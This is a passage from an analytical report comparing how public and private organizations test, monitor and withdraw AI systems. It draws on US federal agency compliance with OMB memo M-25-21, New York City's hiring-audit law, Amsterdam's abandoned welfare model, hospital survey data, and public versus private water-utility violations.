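The deadline comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memorandum known as M-25-21, which gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI.

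Besides testing and monitoring, the safeguards include an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must also train the system's operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback.

Some uses count as high-impact by default, such as facial recognition in law enforcement, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official can take a system out of the category by explaining in writing that its output is not a "principal basis" for decisions. A system can count as high-impact even if a person checks its output.

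A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard without OMB's permission, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. The memorandum sets no penalties and gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by an untested system cannot sue under it.

The same document requires agencies to adopt AI faster, publish strategies for removing barriers, and cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". The number of AI uses at 11 agencies had already nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

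### What the agencies did

After the deadline, a trade publication asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports a wide range of results, including these:

| Agency | Action on high-impact AI | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented safeguards for 90 uses; withdrew or retired four others | Nothing, by its own account |
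| Labor | Documented safeguards for its one use | Nothing, by its own account |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one use | Monitoring protocols and an independent review |
| State | Retired one use and kept two | Information on appeals for both |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | Nothing, since the rules no longer applied to them |
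| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses | Nothing, if they classified their systems correctly |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update | Unknown |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence of caution. Its 90 AI uses include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department stopped using four systems when the deadline came. Those four may have failed tests, or the department may not have finished the paperwork.

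Reclassifying a system can be legitimate. An office assistant such as Copilot may well not belong in a category meant for decisions about rights and safety. But reclassification is also the easiest way to avoid the rules, because it removes all the safeguards indefinitely, while a waiver covers only particular ones and must be renewed every year. This may be why FedScoop found hardly any waivers.

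A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept this as an excuse, because everyone had known the deadline for a year. Many of the safeguards also resembled those in a Biden administration memorandum from March 2024, so agencies had about two years to prepare.

### Homeland Security's changing labels

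The Department of Homeland Security's inventory, published in January 2026, listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The department had therefore exempted nearly half of these 97 uses.

Its usual explanation was that the software only supported a decision. It gave this reason for exempting ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers find enforcement leads. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls it a fallacy to argue that a person reviews the output. MiDAS illustrates the danger of relying on human review, since investigators had handled thousands of the fraud findings that Michigan later reversed.

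Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) started using some tools before their safeguards were ready. It had used Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, since May 2025, but in January the app still had no finished impact assessment, monitoring protocols, fail-safe or appeal process. That month, ICE also started using software to score job applicants' résumés before finishing the software's pre-deployment testing.

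The department's next inventory appeared in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that it filled in most of the missing information on safeguards, but several entries had changed in other ways:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without explanation, and deleted the safeguards it had previously recorded.
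- ICE relabeled a license plate reader as a pilot, a category exempt from the minimum safeguards, although the tool had been operating since September 2025.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool up into the high-impact category and described its safeguards.

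ICE also retired the résumé software and the Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to evade the authorities. The deadline may have prompted these decisions, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not been useful. If so, its retirement is weak evidence of how ICE treats a system that is useful to the agency but harms other people.

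Judgments of the DHS AI inventory depend on the standard used. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that government auditors found the required information in the January version, but that it revealed little about how well the enforcement tools performed. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and ICE failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

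The department has since given itself more freedom through a directive that took effect in September. The directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact systems.

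The government's human resources agency, OPM, has also narrowed the high-impact category in practice. M-25-21 presumes that screening job applicants is high-impact, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM thinks software that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't.

### Auditors without power to compel

The Small Business Administration shows why an agency's report of no high-impact AI uses may be weak evidence that it has none. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* describes an audit that found gaps in the agency's public disclosures. In September 2026, the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses and for an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had required such a board by July 2025.

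Agencies also miss chances to learn from one another's mistakes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. None of the four was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms gave the agency the right to test a product. Officials said their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change this, but GAO still lists the recommendations to Veterans Affairs and others as open.

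OMB's own guidance also has gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on privacy, found that it fully addressed only two of the ten challenges that a panel of experts had identified. These audits cover rules and records but do not measure how often the systems make mistakes, so they cannot establish whether an agency with complete paperwork causes less harm.

Tight budgets can weaken safeguards even where the rules are clear. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, who told a conference in October that "we just don't have the resources anymore" for people to oversee AI at each step. He would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor the networks they use. A Customs and Border Protection official disagreed and supported keeping people involved. M-25-21 still requires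 human oversight for high-impact systems, so Rojas's approach could be enough only for other uses.

### Private employers and New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, sets a similar test for private employers. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the software for bias, and must publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates.

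The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 still meets the audit requirement.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for compliance with the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers did not accuse the other employers of breaking the law. It covers only software that replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing audit can therefore mean that an employer has no such software, considers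 its software exempt, or is breaking the law.

An employer also has a reason not to publish a low impact ratio. The ratio could give rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department also has no competitors, and it did not check the companies carefully.

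Federal agencies have a better public record than these employers. Veterans Affairs and Labor alone reported safeguards for 91 systems, while fewer than 5% of the 391 employers had posted an audit. But the employers' compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many used software that the law covers. It would be 6% if 300 did and 50% if only 36 did. New York employers also need an outside auditor, whereas a federal agency can use its own staff if they did not help develop the system.

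Neither sector has a clear advantage when enforcement is weak. Both rules let organizations decide whether they are covered, and both public and private organizations have used that freedom. The main difference is that outsiders can see when an agency has changed a label by comparing two versions of a federal inventory, while an employer's decision that its software is exempt leaves no public record.

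### A welfare model that Amsterdam abandoned

Amsterdam is a strong example of caution by a public body. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, describes how the city developed Smart Check, a machine learning model, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Applicants had no other provider. Officials knew from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal how much harm such a system could do.

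The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and did not give it applicants' nationality or gender. When they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. They then changed how much weight each past case had in training, which greatly reduced the difference.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the deputy mayor responsible, ended the project. The city had spent about €500,000 on it.

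Amsterdam met all three measures of caution. The pilot mattered because earlier tests had suggested that the developers had largely fixed the problem. Abandoning a pilot was easier than ending Robodebt would have been, since Australia's budget already depended on Robodebt's savings. Welfare recipients also had some influence through a council that represented them and opposed the model. The city therefore faced organized critics before the launch, which is a reason to wait according to the theory of blame avoidance.

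Stopping did not guarantee fair treatment. Caseworkers still choose which applications to investigate, and they can be biased too.

### Why governments cancel systems

*Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, examines 61 automated systems that governments in several Western countries paused or cancelled. The most common reason, which contributed to 31 of the decisions, was that the government body itself doubted the system was effective. Public criticism, press investigations and lawsuits also contributed to many cancellations, often in combination.

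These findings show that public bodies sometimes abandon systems after reviewing the results themselves, contrary to the impression left by Robodebt and MiDAS. But an ineffective system costs the agency itself money, so it is easier to drop than one like Robodebt. The 61 cases also don't show how often governments cancel bad systems, because nobody has counted the ones that stayed in use.

No similar collection exists for companies, though they abandon systems too. Amazon built an experimental tool to rate job applicants, discovered by 2015 that it was biased against women, and disbanded the team by early 2017. The public learned about it from a Reuters report in October 2018. Other companies may have cancelled biased systems without outsiders finding out, so the larger number of known cancellations by governments is not evidence that governments are more cautious.

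### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024, Colin Lecher reported in the news outlet The Markup that it was advising them to break the law. For example, it wrongly told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who used housing vouchers.

Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged errors but kept the chatbot online while the city tried to fix it. It was still running in January 2026, about 22 months after Lecher's report, when Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down. Mamdani called the chatbot unusable and presented its closure as a way to save money. MyCity therefore fits blame-avoidance theory's account of successors better than Robodebt or the Dutch scandal.

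Business owners could ignore the chatbot and ask a lawyer or a commercial AI model instead, but the city lost no revenue when they did, so their leaving put little pressure on the city. Users who followed the chatbot's advice could face fines or lawsuits.

The city governments of Amsterdam and New York have no market competitors, but Amsterdam ended its project after a pilot, while New York kept a faulty chatbot online for almost two years. Amsterdam had decided in advance to test its model on a limited number of cases and judge the results. New York had already opened its chatbot to the public, and Mayor Adams had promoted it as an achievement of his administration.

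### The Pentagon's race

Military agencies face a pressure that city governments don't, because rival states are developing AI too. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, is unusually open about the effect of this pressure in its strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026. It declares that "speed wins" and that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

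The strategy applies this judgment to daily work in several ways:

- Leaders must treat decisions about risk "as if we were at war".
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The listed "blockers" include policies on testing, evaluation and certification that slow down experiments and fielding.
- Officials must report every month on how fast the main projects deploy AI.
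- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The racing models predict this reasoning, with a rival state in place of a rival company. The department has no market competitors, but it also tries to create competition internally. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", the strategy calls for small teams to compete on published measures of performance. Forethought's warning that teams inside a single project can race one another is therefore already relevant to a government program.

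The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy's AI strategy also treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. Daily users of GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Much of this use is routine office work, and rapid adoption alone is not evidence of carelessness.

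Staffing is a more worrying sign. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. The department counted 378 AI uses that month, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, although the individual services and agencies carry out most of the safeguards themselves. The strategy was only a month old in February, so it probably did not cause the shortage, but it made the shortage more dangerous by setting a faster pace for everyone else.

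The strategy sets priorities and does not prove that any particular system was deployed without adequate tests. Some of the approvals it would remove may be redundant, and slow approval can leave soldiers with worse equipment. Legal requirements still apply, but M-25-21 provides little protection here because it does not cover AI in national security systems.

Market competition also affects the Pentagon indirectly. In the Department of War's announcement of the strategy, Under Secretary Emil Michael promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry". The department wants to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a main criterion when choosing suppliers. If competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly, military evaluators may have only 30 days to find the faults, unless the company gives them earlier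 access.

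## Hospitals under public and private ownership

US hospitals allow a closer comparison of public and private safeguards than federal agencies and private employers do, because those agencies and employers use different software for different purposes. State and local governments own some hospitals, nonprofit organizations own most, and investors own the rest. All three kinds answer the same survey and use AI for much the same work, such as predicting which patients will get worse. Many also buy their AI from the same few companies.

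### What the survey measures

Every year the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade group, sends a questionnaire on information technology to the chief executive of each US hospital. It has covered AI since 2023. In the *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), hospitals report what share of their predictive models have been evaluated using data from "your hospital or health system". They answer separately for accuracy, bias, and monitoring after launch, choosing from all, most, some, few, none or don't know.

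Predictive models estimate a risk from patterns in past records. To check the accuracy of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a hospital might measure how many real cases the model catches and how often it raises a false alarm. To check for bias, the hospital would compare those rates between groups of patients. Both checks matter because a model can work well where it was built and badly elsewhere. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, quoted in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), warns that hospitals with little money often buy "off the shelf" models designed for very different patients.

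The survey covers testing and monitoring, but not the third measure of caution, withdrawing a model after a warning. A hospital can also give the same answer whether it checked a model's accuracy before launch or a year after.

### Public hospitals adopted later and checked less

A federal data brief from September 2025 breaks down hospitals' answers by type of owner. It covers 2,080 hospitals in 2024 and excludes federally run ones, such as Veterans Affairs hospitals. The last three rows of this table show what share of the hospitals that used predictive AI had checked all or most of their models.

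| | Government | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the sample | 355 | 1,503 | 222 |
| Used predictive AI | 44% | 80% | 69% |
| Checked accuracy | 53% | 72% | 83% |
| Checked for bias | 43% | 55% | 83% |
| Monitored models after launch | 48% | 56% | 81% |

Public hospitals were slower than private ones to adopt predictive AI, and those that had adopted it were less likely to check it. If caution had caused the delay, the public hospitals that adopted AI should have been at least as likely to check it as private hospitals were. The figures also go against the theory of incomplete contracts, which predicts that private owners skimp more than public owners on safeguards that contracts don't specify.

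The gap between public and nonprofit hospitals is recent. In 2023, public hospitals were at 55% for accuracy and 35% for bias, and nonprofits were at 60% and 38%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nonprofits then improved much faster. The 2024 difference in monitoring, 48% for public hospitals and 56% for nonprofits, was also not significant.

Public hospitals' later adoption of AI limited how many patients encountered unchecked models. Out of every 100 public hospitals, about 44 used predictive AI, including about 21 that did not report checking most of their models for accuracy. The equivalent figure is 22 for nonprofit hospitals and 12 for for-profit ones. For bias checks, the figures are 25 for public hospitals, 36 for nonprofits and 12 for for-profits. Public hospitals were therefore no more likely than nonprofits to be running mostly unchecked models, but only because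 fewer public hospitals used predictive AI at all.

Some hospitals that did not report checking their AI models may have checked them without the respondent knowing. Across all owners, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI answered "don't know" about accuracy checks, 21% about bias checks and 18% about monitoring. Only about 3% to 5% said they had checked none of their models. The brief does not break down these answers by owner, so respondents' lack of knowledge could explain part of the public hospitals' shortfall. That would still be a poor sign, since the respondent is supposed to be the person who knows most about the hospital's technology.

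### Chains, vendors and money

Public hospitals are more often small, rural and independent than other hospitals. Each of these traits is associated with less checking of AI, regardless of who owns the hospital.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Checked accuracy | Checked for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a chain | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
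| Customers of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |

The difference in accuracy checks is 35 points between chain and independent hospitals, compared with 19 points between nonprofit and public ones. For chain membership alone to explain the 19 points, it would have to be about 54 percentage points more common among nonprofit hospitals that use AI than among public ones that do (19 divided by 35). Chain membership probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the choice of vendor, size and location could each explain some of the rest.

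Studies of adoption show how much such factors can matter. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares hospitals that were alike in size, location, vendor and chain membership, using the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

| Difference from government hospitals in the share using predictive models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
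|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 31 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| For-profit | 18 points higher | 8.5 points lower |

Most of the public hospitals' delay in adopting AI is therefore associated with their other characteristics. Belonging to a chain raised the chance of adoption by 27 percentage points and using a leading vendor raised it by 21, both far more than nonprofit ownership did. For-profit hospitals adopted AI more slowly than otherwise similar public ones.

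The gap in checking might shrink in the same way, but Huang and colleagues report evaluation rates only for all hospitals together. Adjustment can also understate the effect of public ownership. If a county finds it politically difficult to let its hospital join a chain, the hospital's independence is partly a result of public ownership, and holding independence constant removes that part of the effect.

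Money probably matters as well. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in the 2023 survey, Nong's team found more local evaluation in hospitals with higher margins, in chains, and in hospitals that had built their own models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the team's suggested reasons for skipping evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the possible harm, and a belief that nobody requires it. A hospital without a data scientist has these problems whether or not it has local competitors.

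The team's list also includes the absence of a financial incentive, which competition could supply only if patients knew which hospitals tested their software.

### How far to trust the for-profit figures

For-profit hospitals have the best record in the federal brief, but the brief includes only 222 of them, and large companies own many for-profit hospitals. If a head office fills in the survey for all its hospitals, those answers represent one decision. If one company owned half the for-profit hospitals using AI, for example, a single employee's answer could move the for-profit rate by 50 percentage points.

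Two patterns in the data suggest that something like this happened. Checking for bias is harder than checking accuracy, and the rate of bias checks was lower than the rate of accuracy checks by 17 points among nonprofits and 10 points among public hospitals. Among for-profits, the two rates were identical in both years, at 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024.

The second pattern is a sudden drop in for-profit hospitals reporting that they develop their own models. Among those using predictive AI, 83% said in 2023 that they had developed some of it themselves, compared with 43% a year later. The share among nonprofits changed by one percentage point. It is unlikely that so many hospitals separately gave up their own models within a year. A few head offices may have answered differently, or a different set of chains may have taken part.

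The question's wording also favors chains because it counts an evaluation that used data from the hospital "or health system". A hospital can therefore answer yes if its parent company tested the model on patients in another state. Such a test is better than none, but it could miss the local differences that make testing necessary.

For-profit and public hospitals may also use different kinds of models. Huang and colleagues found that for-profit hospitals were 26 percentage points more likely than comparable public ones to use machine learning for scheduling, and less likely to use it to recommend treatments. A hospital can easily check a model that predicts missed appointments, because it learns within days who turned up. Checking whether a recommended treatment was the best one is much harder. Some of the for-profit hospitals' lead could therefore come from using models that are easier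 to check.

Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and nobody inspected the evaluations. The chief information officer usually answers the survey, and at 55% of hospitals a senior technology executive is among those accountable for evaluating the models. Many respondents were therefore reporting on their own work. This would distort the comparison only if one kind of hospital exaggerated more than another, and there is no way to tell from the survey whether that happened.

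### Waiting for generative AI

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examined 2,174 hospitals' 2024 answers about generative AI, which writes text such as summaries of a doctor's conversation with a patient.

| Owner | Already using it | Planning to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 16.9% | 19.6% | 63.5% |
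| Nonprofit | 41.1% | 20.8% | 38.1% |
| For-profit | 6.5% | 51.4% | 42.1% |

After Everson and colleagues adjusted for vendor, size, finances and experience with predictive AI, ownership no longer made a significant difference to whether a hospital was in the last column. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or about to start, public hospitals were 12 percentage points less likely than nonprofits to have already started, and for-profits were 24 points less likely.

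In the same study, among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% of those that routinely did one of the three kinds of check were already using generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. After adjustment, hospitals that did all three were still 12 percentage points less likely than those that did one to have already started, rather than to be planning to start within a year.

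Everson and colleagues suggest that some of the hospitals waiting to adopt AI had little experience evaluating it, while others had the skills to go ahead but wanted better evidence first. In the second group, slow adoption may have been caution. For-profit hospitals seem to belong to that group, since most of them reported thorough checks and half planned to start soon. Public hospitals reported the fewest checks, so inexperience or lack of money more likely explains the delay at many of them.

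Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 61% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records systems in 2025, up from about 32% a year earlier. The share using generative AI was 77% when separate tools were included. For-profit hospitals had caught up, with an adjusted rate less than one percentage point below that of public hospitals. Nonprofits were 5 points ahead of public hospitals, a smaller difference than those associated with chain membership (16 points), high operating margins (11 points) and using Epic, the largest records vendor (20 points).

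It is unknown whether the hospitals that waited used the year to test anything. The 2025 survey included the questions on checking and, for the first time, a separate version of them for generative AI, but the answers do not appear to have been published by type of owner.

"For-profit" may also be too broad a category. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them within several years. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) used a separate 2024 survey to compare hospitals owned by these firms with others. After adjustment, 33% of private equity hospitals had fully integrated AI into at least one area of their work, compared with 9% of other for-profit hospitals. The rate for nonprofits was 32%, but that group included government hospitals, so the study cannot separate public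 hospitals from private nonprofits.

These estimates are based on only 70 private equity hospitals and 105 other for-profit ones. About a quarter of the other for-profit hospitals answered the questions on AI, compared with 58% of the nonprofit and public group. When Friebel and colleagues allowed for regional differences and for similarities among hospitals in the same chain, the gap between the two kinds of for-profit hospital fell to about 20 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. The federal brief's for-profit sample has the same weakness, so this correction matters there too.

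Friebel and colleagues also found that regulation and safety were a challenge with AI for 71% of nonprofit and public hospitals, compared with 50% of private equity hospitals. Nonprofit and public hospitals may take safety more seriously, or they may find the rules harder to follow.

### Concentrated and competitive markets

None of these comparisons measures competition, which varies separately from ownership. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) used the 2025 survey to examine competition directly. They expected hospitals facing weaker competition to use less AI.

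Their measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to describe how far a few organizations dominate a market. To calculate it, they took each hospital's percentage share of inpatient admissions in its region, squared it, and added up the squares. Suppose a region has four hospitals, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of admissions. The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

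A region with a single hospital scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum. Twenty hospitals of equal size would score 20 × 5² = 500. Squaring gives large hospitals extra weight, so the index rises when one hospital grows larger than the rest, even if the number of hospitals stays the same. Chen and Yan classified market concentration as low below 1,000, moderate from 1,000 to 1,800, and high above 1,800.

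One study found no consistent link between market concentration and hospitals' use of AI. After adjustment for ownership, size, chain membership and other factors, hospitals in highly concentrated markets were 0.2 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those in markets with low concentration. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.9 points less likely to 5.2 points more likely, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

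Two of Chen and Yan's other results were statistically significant. Hospitals in highly concentrated markets were 6.7 percentage points more likely to use generative AI both inside and outside their records systems. Those in moderately concentrated markets used both their records vendor and another supplier for slightly fewer generative tasks. But Chen and Yan made 20 adjusted comparisons of this kind across two definitions of use. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so two are weak evidence of a real effect.

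The same analysis separates ownership from competition. Among hospitals facing similar market concentration, private hospitals were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely than public ones, depending on the technology, to use it both inside and outside their records systems. Hospitals in chains were 31 to 39 points more likely to do so than those outside chains. The gaps between private and public hospitals are larger than those Huang and colleagues found, perhaps because Chen and Yan did not adjust for the records vendor. On this evidence, public hospitals' slow adoption of AI has little to do with a lack of rivals.

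Chen and Yan's index could hide an effect of competition because it treats every hospital as a separate competitor, even when several have the same owner. If one chain owned ten of the twenty equal hospitals in the earlier example, it would have half the market. The index should then be 50² + (10 × 5²) = 2,750, which counts as high concentration, but their method would still give 500. Some markets in the low-concentration category may therefore have had little competition. The index is also based on inpatient admissions, so it may not reflect competition for outpatients, who usually have more time to choose.

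The larger limitation is that Chen and Yan measured whether hospitals used AI, not whether they tested it first. If two hospitals start using the same sepsis model in the same month, both count as users, even if only one tested it on past patients beforehand. Competition could therefore affect whether hospitals test a model without changing the adoption rate.

No published study seems to have linked market concentration to local evaluation, although the data for one exist. The survey Chen and Yan used includes questions on whether hospitals checked their models, and the latest version (American Hospital Association, 2026) repeats the question about predictive models. It also identifies hospitals that routinely use particular tools, such as software that flags bleeding in head scans, so researchers could compare hospitals that use AI for the same task. They would need to count each chain as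 one competitor and compare hospitals with similar owners, vendors and budgets. If hospitals with fewer rivals were more likely to have checked their models, this would be the first direct support for the assumption.

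## Safety compliance in water, power and other industries

Inspectors have recorded safety violations by water utilities, power plants and vehicle testing stations for decades. Researchers can therefore measure the effects of ownership and competition on safety separately in these industries, which nobody has yet done for hospital AI. Breaking a pollution rule differs from deploying AI carelessly, but many of these rules require practices that careful AI deployment also needs, such as testing, monitoring and acting when something goes wrong.

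### Public owners and the political cost of complying

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied two US laws that apply to public and private owners alike. For the Clean Air Act, they used 2000–2011 records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used 2010–2013 records on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for differences such as size, past violations, local poverty and state.

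| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Size of the gap | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital out of compliance during the year | 9% more likely | 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Plant or hospital with a high-priority violation | 20% more likely | 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | 0.02 a year | Yes |
| Water utility's monitoring violations | 29% more | 0.18 a year | Yes |
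| Any sanction for a plant or hospital in violation | 1% less likely | Under 1 percentage point | No |
| Fine for a plant or hospital in violation | 20% less likely | 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility in violation | 3% less likely | 3 percentage points | No |

Most of these gaps are smaller than the percentages make them sound. A public water utility would commit 0.02 extra health violations a year, or one every 50 years. The gap in monitoring violations is wider, at about one extra every five or six years. It is also better evidence about management, because a utility may have to draw on a polluted river but can decide whether to take its samples on time. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air pollution analysis to every type of large facility, the difference between public and private owners was no longer significant.

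They argue that complying is politically harder for public managers. A private utility that needs new equipment can usually recover the money by raising its prices, but a public manager has to persuade elected officials, who may have other priorities, to support higher bills or taxes.

Suppose new filters would cost a water utility $5 million (the figures are invented). A private owner that goes without them has a 50% chance of a $12 million fine, an expected loss of $6 million, so it buys the filters. A city utility would pay the same $5 million, but buying the filters would also do political damage that its manager considers as bad as losing another $3 million. If the city utility's chance of the fine is 40%, the manager weighs an expected fine of $4.8 million against the equivalent of $8 million for complying, and puts off buying the filters. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to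 change that decision, and the city's residents would end up paying it.

Regulators are less likely to fine the city because doing so also hurts them politically. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business for polluting. Public bodies also have allies who can change the rules for them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation.

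The violation records fit this theory, but Konisky and Teodoro did not measure political costs directly. Public facilities may also have harder jobs, since governments often serve people and places that private companies avoid. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warns against treating the results as a simple case for privatization, which can reduce accountability.

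The results for power plants and hospitals may also reflect competition, because only some of them have rivals. Water utilities are a better test of the effect of ownership, because laying a second set of pipes is so expensive that households have only one supplier, whether a city or a company owns it.

### Conflicting results from water monopolies

Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used a much larger set of water systems, including restaurants and campsites with their own supply. Depending on the adjustments, public systems had roughly 5 to 10 more violations of contaminant limits per 1,000 systems each year than private ones. But they had 85 to 95 fewer violations for failing to monitor the water or report the results. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?*, a study of 52,011 municipal systems, found that private owners did worse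 on water quality and, by a larger margin, on procedures.

| Study | Systems | Years | More water quality violations | More monitoring or procedural violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konisky and Teodoro | 4,277, all serving at least 10,000 people | 2010–2013 | Public | Public |
| Fu and colleagues | 317,587 of all sizes | 1988–2017 | Public | Private |
| *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* | 52,011 municipal systems | 2010–2013 | Private | Private |

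System size explains part of the disagreement. In the study of 52,011 systems, private owners complied better in larger systems, and the largest private systems may have done better than public ones. Konisky and Teodoro left out small systems, where private owners did worst.

Missing tests could explain another part of the difference, because a system that skips a test won't record any contaminant violation the test would have found. Suppose a public and a private water system each exceed a contaminant limit ten times in a year. The public system tests every time and records ten contaminant violations. The private system skips six of the tests, so it records six monitoring violations and only four contaminant violations, even though its water is just as bad.

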